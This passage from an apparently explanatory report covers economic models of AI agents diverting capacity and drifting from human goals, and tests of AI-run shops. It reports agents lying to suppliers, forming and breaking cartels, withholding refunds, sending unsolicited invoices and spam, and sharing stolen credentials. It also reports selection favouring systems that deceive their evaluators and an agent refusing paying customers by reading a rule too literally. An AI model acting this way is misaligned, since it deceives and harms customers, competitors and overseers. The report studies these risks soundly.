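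When the feedback is strong, the same firms with the same agents can end up in very different situations. In an example from Pinter, a common loss leaves people with only 1% of output, and his formulas give three possible equilibria.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | Chance of a common loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 14% |
| 35% | 92% | 83% |
| 87% | 66% | 99% |

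In each row, agents expect a certain amount of diversion and respond in a way that makes the expectation correct. The middle row is unstable, because a small mistake in expectations pushes the economy towards one of the others. If ψ were about 18% higher, the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear and only one with very high diversion would remain, so a gradual change in what agents value could cause a sudden collapse. Even the best equilibrium carries a 14% chance of ruin, but Pinter chose these numbers to show that several equilibria can exist.

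A common loss can also restore discipline for a while. In a multi-year version of the model, a loss of 20% of income leaves less money to invest in AI. Useful capacity becomes scarce and therefore more profitable, so agents divert less, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. The risk rises again as households rebuild the AI stock.

Concentration among AI suppliers can increase or reduce diversion, depending on which of two effects is larger. When one supplier's system directs the AI at many firms, it takes into account that diversion lowers the wages those firms pay, which makes diversion cheaper. It also takes into account that diversion endangers all its clients at once, which discourages it.

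### Too much AI capacity, or too little

An owner deciding how much AI to install allows for the agent diverting some of it, but takes wages and the risk of a shared loss as given. When all firms expand together, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages agents to divert more. This raises the chance of a shared loss, which encourages still more diversion. In Pinter's example of a single industry, owners install one unit of capacity, but human welfare would be highest at about 0.86 units.

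With two industries, firms can install too little AI capacity instead of too much. Suppose people buy software and devices together, and software agents divert much of their capacity to their own ends while device agents divert almost none. Adding AI capacity in devices produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful software work then pays better, so the software agents return some capacity to it. In Pinter's example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in software and 0.25% in devices, and each small addition to device capacity reduces total diversion by about 2% of the amount added. Device makers install too little because they ignore this benefit to others.

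Pinter tried 27 combinations of weights on the proxy scores, and expanding the device industry raised welfare in 25 of them, so the example does not depend on one particular choice of agents' objectives. Total diversion fell in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the gain in useful production outweighed the added danger. The result does depend on the goods being hard to replace with each other. If buyers can easily switch from software to devices, a shortage of software raises its price too little to change what the agents do.

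This makes a tax on AI capacity hard to design. In the example, a small charge on software capacity raises welfare, but a small charge on device capacity lowers it. A regulator who cannot tell which industry is which could more safely charge both equally, which raises welfare in all 27 combinations. This result is useful within the model, but no government could use it to set an actual tax rate.

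Owners can also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests, so that software that only appears to work earns no credit. In Pinter's model, such verification lowers ψ, and agents divert less. But when all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Each owner ignores this effect, so without a common danger, owners would buy slightly too much verification. If there is a common danger, verification also protects other firms, so owners may buy too much or too little.

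Pinter gets a clearer result when firms pay for verification by buying less AI. Welfare rises if firms together move a little more spending from capacity to verification than their owners would choose individually. Better control makes up for the smaller stock of AI, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the common danger both fall. The boards in Critch's scenario make the opposite trade, giving up control for speed when they cancel their meetings.

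### How large is the problem now?

No one has good data on how much computing AI agents divert, so Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central guesses were that agents would divert 1% to 6.5% of capacity if there were no common danger. They also guessed that if agents diverted 10%, the chance of a common loss would be 0.5% to 2.5%, and that such a loss would leave people with 80% to 90% of their income.

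With these values, the model has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. Agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback from common danger raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. Market discipline works fairly well on these figures.

The figures are weak evidence, however. The low diversion comes mostly from the AI models' answers, and Pinter's equations only added the feedback. He could not verify which versions of the models had answered. Models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so their twelve answers contain less information than twelve independent measurements would. Two of the AI models' 36 scenarios imply a chance of common loss of about 68% and 83%, and Pinter constructed a combination within one AI model's range of values that brings back three equilibria. He suggests estimating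 his model from data on how agents use capacity and respond to prices, which would be far more informative.

### Why the two models disagree

In Pinter's model, a price change alters what an existing agent does, whereas in Ely and Szentes's model, prices affect only which machines receive electricity, and therefore which software spreads. Pinter's agents have a fixed objective, so ψ never changes. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines inherit their objective, and tiny differences between them can accumulate.

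If Pinter's agents could make copies that inherited their ψ, the effect of competition would depend on who controlled the copying. If owners copied the agents that earned the most profit, average ψ would fall over time, because agents that care less about the score divert less. If agents used diverted capacity to copy themselves, those with a high ψ would multiply fastest, and the economy could drift towards the point where the low-diversion equilibrium disappears.

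Transparency also helps owners more in Ely and Szentes's model than in Pinter's. In Ely and Szentes, an owner who knows what a machine will do can refuse to power it, because better machines are on sale. Pinter's owner already knows what the agent values but gains little from knowing it, because every available agent has the same flaw. Pinter suggests adding rival AI suppliers to the model, so that owners could switch to agents that divert less. This would make the model more like a real market, but owners would again have difficulty telling a faithful agent from one that only looks faithful.

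### AI agents that police one another

People retain some control in both models. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) assumes instead that people write the AI agents' initial rules and then lose all influence, and asks whether the agents could keep one another useful to people. Each agent runs a farm that grows hops or barley, and has to trade with a farm growing the other crop to make beer. It sends some of the beer to people and invests the rest in taking over more farms. A farm that sends people half its beer expands half as fast as one that keeps everything, so farms that send beer to people gradually disappear.

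The generous farms can protect themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones. But as long as all its partners share, a farm that shares and trades with everyone does as well as one that shares and refuses selfish partners. Farms can therefore drop the refusal rule without losing anything, and selfish farms can then spread. Adding a rule against trading with farms that accept selfish partners doesn't solve the problem, because farms can drop that rule in the same way. Chassang proves that no finite number of such rules is stable. A rule that also requires partners to hold the same rule works better, since farms that drop any part of it are excluded from trade.

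Even this rule protects only against small numbers of selfish farms. Suppose a farm that enforces the rule sends half its beer to people. While selfish farms are rare, they find few partners and shrink. When they make up a third of all farms, they grow as fast as the enforcers, who trade twice as often but invest only half their beer. Above a third, they grow faster. Random changes in the rules eventually push the selfish share above a third, and a return is much less likely. With ten farms and very rare changes that are equally likely in both directions, enforcers dominate only about 0.2% of the time under the formula.

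Chassang therefore proposes a pragmatic rule, under which farms share and exclude others fully only when enough farms do the same. He tested the rules in a simulation in which an OpenAI model made all the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. The model could also rewrite each farm's rules after every round. These are the averages from ten runs with each set of starting rules:

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced |
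|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse partners who do not share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Adjust sharing and refusals to what others do | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Pragmatic enforcement gave people the most beer, but sharing declined over time under all four sets of rules. Under the three simpler sets, people received only about 6% of the beer in the final rounds. Farms seldom became openly selfish. The agents kept some language about people in their principles but weakened the commitment, added conditions, or replaced it with notes on which seeds grew best. Chassang sped up the process by replacing 40 farms in every round and often rewriting one of a farm's principles from scratch, so the simulation does not show how fast real agents would drift.

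A drawback of the pragmatic rule is that, in the theoretical version, its followers send people nothing once those followers become too rare, so people lose their supporters' help when they need it most. The rule also relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that each agent can read its partner's real rules, but Ely and Szentes doubt that such transparency is achievable. The second is that production remains spread over many independent farms, but cheap copying of AI managers might create a few enormous firms, and a firm that grew its own hops and barley would have no partner to refuse it.

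### Breeding or natural selection?

A wider debate is whether AI systems evolve by natural selection at all. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that they do, because they differ from one another, some spread more than others, and new versions resemble old ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so he expects competition to produce selfish AI.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI can meet these minimal conditions but reject the conclusion. They think AI development is closer to the breeding of dogs than to the unguided evolution of wolves. Dogs competed to reproduce just as wolves did, but their success depended on pleasing breeders, who often chose docile and obedient animals. Engineers foresee some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from competing systems and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, while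 natural selection works mostly through small, blind variations within a line of descent. Fierce competition between companies does not alter this. Airlines also compete hard, but passengers and regulators favour safe aircraft.

This objection is strong against any argument that infers selfishness directly from competition. It also applies to Ely and Szentes, whose machines install their own software. If a developer instead installed the software on every new machine from a checked master copy, a machine with *h* = 1.01 would still waste some output, but the machines it produced would be normal, so the fault would not spread.

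But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. In Ely and Szentes's model, people control the electricity, yet self-promoting machines still spread because buyers cannot recognise them. The same weakness appears in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), where AI systems design their successors and people decide which systems receive computing. If a system can gain resources by deceiving the people who judge it as well as by being capable, selection favours deception as well as capability. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgment. That would help where success is easy to measure, but a measurable task can become a proxy objective.

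AI agents can also pass on behaviour without copying themselves. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents exchanged techniques and stolen credentials on a shared message board. One agent passed on a mistaken belief about how the task was scored, and its successor accepted it. Chassang compares this with bacteria that acquire resistance to antibiotics by exchanging small rings of DNA. A clean master copy gives little protection if agents pick up bad strategies after installation. Such influence has limits, since some agents in the incident saw what the others were doing, judged it unethical and refused to join in.

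Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, and that this would be very dangerous. Boudry restated the objection in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), after two biologists and an AI researcher published a paper on AI that can evolve. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the three argue that such systems might bring about a major transition in the history of life, of which there have been only seven or eight. The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, because both think the danger grows as people lose control over which systems reproduce.

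Lo and Zhao describe how dependence on people could favour helpful AI, and how that advantage could end. Copies of an AI system share the same software and data centres, so one failure can disable many at once. If people prefer to restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems recover better from such failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selfish line of AI grows by 50% a year and a helpful one by 40% for nine years, and that both suffer a shared failure in the tenth. People restore half of the helpful systems but only a tenth of the selfish ones. The helpful line is then about ten times its original size and the selfish line about four times. If the selfish systems learn to restore half of their own systems without people's help, their line is instead about 19 times its original size, larger than the helpful one.

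People may also stop trying to tell helpful systems from selfish ones, because this takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties have to be strong enough to make selfishness unprofitable, but if they are too strong and the evaluation is imperfect, AI systems gain more by appearing helpful or evading control than by helping.

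## How AI agents behave when told to make a profit

Economic models of AI agents have to assume what goals the agents pursue. Since 2025, companies have also tested this directly by giving agents a business, an email account and an instruction to make money. Most of the tests come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that runs both simulated and real businesses. In its simulations, recent agents usually make a profit, and many lie to suppliers or fix prices with rivals. In real shops, agents have mostly lost money, and several gave too much away.

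### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the best-known simulation, gives an AI model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The agent searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent starts with instructions to maximise profit and is told that its score depends only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

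Scores are averages of five or six runs per model. GPT-6 Astra held the record in September 2026 with $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. The developer's fees for a year of decisions were $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol, so both made about $14,000 after subtracting fees and starting money. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's score.

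A simulated software company has proved harder to run. In CEO-Bench, from Princeton University, the agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and has 500 days to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. It has to infer how satisfied its customers are from complaints and cancellations. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt and only three finished with more money than they started with. A simple fixed rule that used no AI beat nearly all of the models.

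### Price agreements, made and broken

In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so price wars start easily. The agents therefore have an obvious reason to collude, meaning to coordinate to keep prices above the competitive level.

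In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise profits from a vending machine. It organised an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and congratulated itself when the plan worked. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that had run short. The model's successor, Opus 4.7, also used deception.

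Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lying and fewer price agreements. In one run, however, the model raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% under one of these agreements and threatened a third seller with a price war. When it turned down a deal, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of a penalty. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

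Two weeks later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reversed the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing deal that could pass as "market stabilization", but it still finished last.

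In a separate set of business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal, but it tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email as well.

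The most widely reported contest took place in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The agents knew their competitors were AI systems but not which ones. They could send complaints to a management address, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and management never intervened. Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed the first cartel, with a minimum price of $2.15 for bottles of water that cost the sellers $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day, Sol reported it to management and asked for it to be fined or disqualified.

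The truce was fragile because matching a price cut barely punishes the seller that made it. Suppose each of the three machines sells ten bottles a day at $2.15 and earns $6.50. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 could take all thirty sales and earn $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others match it the next day, each sells ten bottles again and earns $6.40. The seller that cut its price then loses ten cents a day compared with the agreement, so its losses take 127 days to cancel the gain. A cartel needs a harsher response than matching. If the other two sold at cost instead, the price cutter would lose $6.50 a day and its gain would be gone within two days.

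Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena runs that July. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It also became a wholesaler, offering rivals discounts only if they charged the retail prices it preferred and threatening a price war if they refused. Sol still finished with more money on average, about $7,400 compared with $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 that month in the solo version, which has no competitors. Some press coverage confused the two versions, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which otherwise gives a useful account of Opus 5's conduct.

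By September the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each model and four Arena games between them. None of the three colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times, but all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 added to its notes a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries.

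### Pricing software that nobody told to collude

Sellers can also collude without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been after each combination of recent prices. It usually chose the price with the best record and sometimes tried another at random. The programs could not communicate and were not designed to collude.

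The economists measured the result by

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers act as a single monopolist. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. They got there by learning the harsh response that the vending cartel lacked. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then climbed back to the old level over several rounds. With four sellers, the gain fell to a little over half.

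These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, so a real company could hardly have trained them on its own customers. Language models remove that obstacle because their general training already covers a good deal about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents built on GPT-4 in a similar two-seller market. Within 300 rounds, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level, again without communicating. Their instructions told them to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Small changes in wording affected prices. For example, agents charged less when reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and the researchers found that such concerns helped keep prices high.

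Later experiments suggest that this kind of collusion depends on the sellers being alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues found that identical agents raised prices about 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to about 10% when one agent gave less weight to future profit than the other. Adding more sellers also undermined the collusion, but differences in model size did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. If most companies in an industry rent pricing agents from the same few suppliers, those agents may be more alike than human managers have been.

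*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It studied German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from about 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did, and the rise took about a year to appear. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, so the finding is less certain than a laboratory result. Still, a delay would be expected if the programs had to learn to stop undercutting each other.

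The Arena agents broke many of their agreements, even though they could write to each other, which ought to make collusion easier. They also had more to gain from undercutting each other than sellers in the laboratory markets did, because most Arena customers went straight to the cheapest machine. In the laboratory markets, a seller that undercuts its competitor wins only some of the other's customers. Collusion without communication is therefore probably the more serious risk with AI-run firms, because it can last longer and leaves no incriminating emails for investigators to find.

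### Real shops and real losses

Anthropic's Project Vend put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions, which closely resembled those in the simulation, were to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Anthropic also told Claudius that it could sell more than ordinary office snacks, so it sold tungsten cubes, often for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and at one point it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

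Anthropic later gave the shop a newer model, better tools and an AI chief executive to impose discipline, and weekly losses became rare. But the chief executive wasn't much stricter than the shopkeeper, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A similar pair of agents at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, though people still restocked them for a fee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' total sales at more than $14,000.

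In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in an expensive part of San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. After four months the shop had lost $62,000, and Luna had proved to be a lenient manager. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $30,000 of the loss. The loss is limited evidence of Luna's ability, both because of the rent and because many new shops with human managers lose money in their first months. The founders say they opened the shop to study what an AI manager can handle, and they also run a café in Stockholm with an AI agent in charge.

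Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Most of the models were idle for most of the time because they had told their own software to wait. They spent about $360 of their money, and the computing cost another $2,800.

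The worst conduct came from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Qwen set up a service that checks software for faults and sent free reports to the owners of public projects. When its email providers cut it off for sending too much, it turned to the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices directly to customers, and sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to people who had ordered nothing. Its reasoning briefly covered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that the invoices were a legitimate way to follow up. Grok collected the addresses of job seekers from a public forum and sent them so many offers to rewrite their CVs that one started a thread to complain. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled the invoices.

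The most recent test, reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), had stricter rules. In November and December 2026, three models each launched five real online businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

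| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little, but it still lost money. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, would not agree to websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran, and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Fable 5.2, by contrast, spent too much. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists two sales and a loss of $503 for Fable's shop, which sold same-day funeral programmes. The two orders brought in $338, so the shop spent about $420 for each $169 order.

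Fable's advertising converted 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710, so they would still have narrowly missed making a profit in three days, which new companies rarely do. Skyfall's agents have done better with at least one of their three businesses, but they took over products that people were already buying. Agents can now carry out most of the steps of running a small online business, but they are still poor at finding customers and at judging when to spend money.

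### Why conduct was harsher in simulation

Instructions explain part of the difference. The prompt that Opus 4.7 received in the simulation included the words "do whatever it takes", and an agent told only about its bank balance might reasonably conclude that nothing else counts. But Claudius was also told to make a profit, and it gave discounts to anyone who asked. Whether the instructions set limits seems to matter more. The agents at Bottleneck Labs had almost no limits, and two of them sent unwanted invoices. Make Me a Million-Bench banned contact with strangers, and its published results mention no spam. TechRepublic describes a test of AI managers in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

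Awareness of being in a simulation is another possible cause. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 wondered which penalties the designers might have programmed. Such behaviour may not carry over to real life, just as people who bluff at poker may be honest elsewhere. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks that people usually know the difference between a game and real life and that nobody has shown the same of current models, Inc. Russia reports. Qwen's invoices support his caution, because it sent them to real people from a real account. Qwen may still have doubted that its surroundings were real, and its stated reasons do not show whether it did.

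Competition explains the cartels, since agents running a single office shop had no competitors to fix prices with. It doesn't explain lying to suppliers or refusing refunds, which agents also did in simulations without competitors. The customers also differed. Claudius dealt with colleagues in a chat channel who kept pressing for discounts, and a model trained to be helpful tends to give in. In the simulation, customers appeared as short emails that an agent could ignore. A poor sense of when to say no could cause both an agent's generosity to people who argue with it and its harshness towards people who can't.

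The model version probably matters most. In the same simulation, Claude models went from refusing collusion on ethical grounds to organising it, then became more honest, then less so, and by September were rejecting collusion but still lying to suppliers. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 quoted true prices and GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol did. Because behaviour changes this much between versions, it is risky to attribute differences between the Claudius of 2025 and the Opus 5 of 2026 to simulation.

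No published test has varied these causes one at a time. The closest comparison is between Fable 5 in simulation and Fable 5.2 with real customers. Fable 5 formed cartels in most runs of one simulation, while Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form because that would be a false statement about identity. Gemini 4 Neon, working under the same rules, twice entered invented dates. But Fable 5 had also refused to commit insurance fraud in simulation, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm. If that is right, the refusal to invent a birth date is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would treat a competitor.

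### Models trained to win customers

AI agents' conduct changes from version to version because their training changes, and one experiment tested the effect of training that rewards sales. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou of Stanford University trained two small language models to compete for an audience. In the sales task, two copies of a model each wrote a pitch for the same product, and another language model, simulating customers, chose between them. The researchers then trained the models on the winning pitches. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the customers' reasons for choosing. Two other tasks used the same method with election speeches and social media posts.

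| Task | Gain from training | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Attracting attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

Deception increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. This fits the theorems about incomplete targets. The reward did not include truthfulness, so training favored small exaggerations wherever they won more customers. A company that trained a sales agent on its own order data could produce the same effect without intending or noticing it.

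The percentages are relative increases, so they do not measure how common lies were. A bigger limitation is that the simulated customers saw only the pitch and never received the product, so they could not return it or warn their friends if it disappointed them. A real shop that exaggerates loses money later through returns and bad reviews, so a model trained on a year of profits might learn to be more honest than one trained on a single sale. This incentive to be honest would be weakest for things buyers cannot judge even after using them, such as food supplements or financial advice. It would be weaker still in elections, because voters cannot take back their votes.

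### Did misconduct pay?

If dishonest agents reliably earned more, competition would favour them, as Critch fears. The vending machine scores are a rough test of whether they do. The balances below come from solo runs, while the descriptions of conduct also cover the Arena.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
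| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, joined cartels, ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others to gain an advantage |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a cartel and broke it, but paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices, misled rivals |
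| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, refused collusion |

Honest models rank both first and last, so there's no clear link between lying and earnings. GPT-5.5 also did better against competitors than its solo score suggests, finishing ahead of Opus 4.8 in one Arena contest and of Fable 5 in another. Newer models are more capable as well as different in character, and the difference in skill far outweighs the effect of honesty. Opus 4.8 stopped lying and earned much less than Opus 4.7, but it also made mistakes that mostly had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty.

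Individual acts are more informative than total earnings. Withholding refunds earned very little. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If both received similar claims, Opus 5 saved about $108 per run, yet Sol still finished roughly $400 ahead. Lying to suppliers can earn much more. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda when it told another wholesaler that it paid $1.00, and the wholesaler matched the invented price. On 100 cans a week, saving 35 cents each would add up to almost $1,800 over the rest of the year, about a fifth of the model's average final balance. Lying was quicker than asking more suppliers, though Astra's record suggests an honest agent might have found the same price that way.

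The simulation also leaves out most of the penalties for dishonesty. Wholesalers don't warn each other about a customer who invents quotes, management never acts on a complaint, and no one sues. Some penalties did occur in the experiment at Bottleneck Labs, where email providers blocked the worst spammers and a job seeker publicly warned others. Neither the spam nor the invoices brought in any revenue from customers. But when its email was blocked, Qwen switched to a method that reached people more reliably. The researchers cancelled the invoices, so we don't know how many of the 50 recipients would have paid.

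## Would AI-run firms use up land, energy and clean air that people need?

In the extinction scenarios, automated companies use up the farmland, water and clean air that people need to survive. No AI agent has to lie or break a contract for this to happen, and an agent that lies to a wholesaler about the price of soda does little lasting harm. Companies could use up these resources in two ways.

AI-run firms could outbid people for things that have a price, such as land, electricity and water. For example, a farmer might lease a field to a solar company because it offers more than the tenant who grows corn there. The farmer and the company both gain, but the field no longer grows corn. AI-run firms could also pollute, which damages things nobody sells, such as clean air and a stable climate. If people had more money, they could win back the field but not the clean air. A pollution tax could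 clean the air without helping anyone who can't afford food.

### Why it matters that machines do not eat

Human-run industry took land and polluted the air for two centuries. It never had a reason to displace farming altogether, because its workers and customers had to eat, and the wages it paid supported demand for food. Pollution bad enough to poison a town also made workers ill, which cost employers money. These protections were weak, and many towns stayed filthy for decades, but they limited the damage.

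An industry in which machines work for other machines would lack both protections. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and pollution rises in some regions because its toxicity to people is "of no consequence to machines". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete targets implies that a profit target would not protect the air either.

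Computers need clean air and cooling. Corrosive gases damage circuits, and a single rack of advanced AI servers gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, according to the International Energy Agency in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. But a company can filter and cool the air in one building, whereas people and crops need clean air across entire regions.

### A hectare in Illinois

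Illinois has some of the world's best farmland, and developers already compete for it. *Rents and Prices Outlook* (Worrell, Tsay and Schnitkey, 2026) reports crop rents from a survey of the state's farm managers and appraisers. *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (AgriNews, 2026) adds that 62.5% of respondents put new solar and wind leases at $1,000 to $1,999 an acre, and none gave a lower figure.

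Data-centre developers usually buy land instead of renting it. Mauro (2026), in *Where value is created in data center land*, analysed 80 American land sales. The yearly cost of bought land can be estimated as the interest the buyer gives up on the purchase price, here 4.7%, the rate ten-year US government bonds paid in mid-2026.

| Use of the land | Yearly rent or equivalent, per hectare |
|---|---|
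| Crops, Illinois, poorest soil class | $560 |
| Crops, Illinois, best soil class | $950 |
| Solar or wind, Illinois, most common range | $2,470–$4,940 |
| Data centre, sites over 1,000 acres | $3,250 |
| Data centre, central Ohio, Phoenix and Atlanta | $11,600–$53,400 |
| Data centre, Northern Virginia | $325,000 |

Cropland rents are the lower figure in every one of these comparisons, even though they are high in Illinois. The average US cropland rent is $160 an acre, or about $395 a hectare, according to Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 Per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026).

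Developers could pay much more for land if they had to, because it is a small part of their costs. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports that land makes up 7% of the cost of building a data centre on a new site, even before counting the chips. Jacobs's *Farmers are rejecting massive offers as AI data centers hunt for land* describes a 2.2-gigawatt project in Kentucky that would cover about 2,000 acres. At $195 per kilowatt a month, the average rent for data-centre space in CBRE's *Fast-Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025*, the project could bring in up to $6.4 million per hectare a year. Most of that would pay for buildings and equipment, but a hectare of the best corn land brings in less than $3,000.

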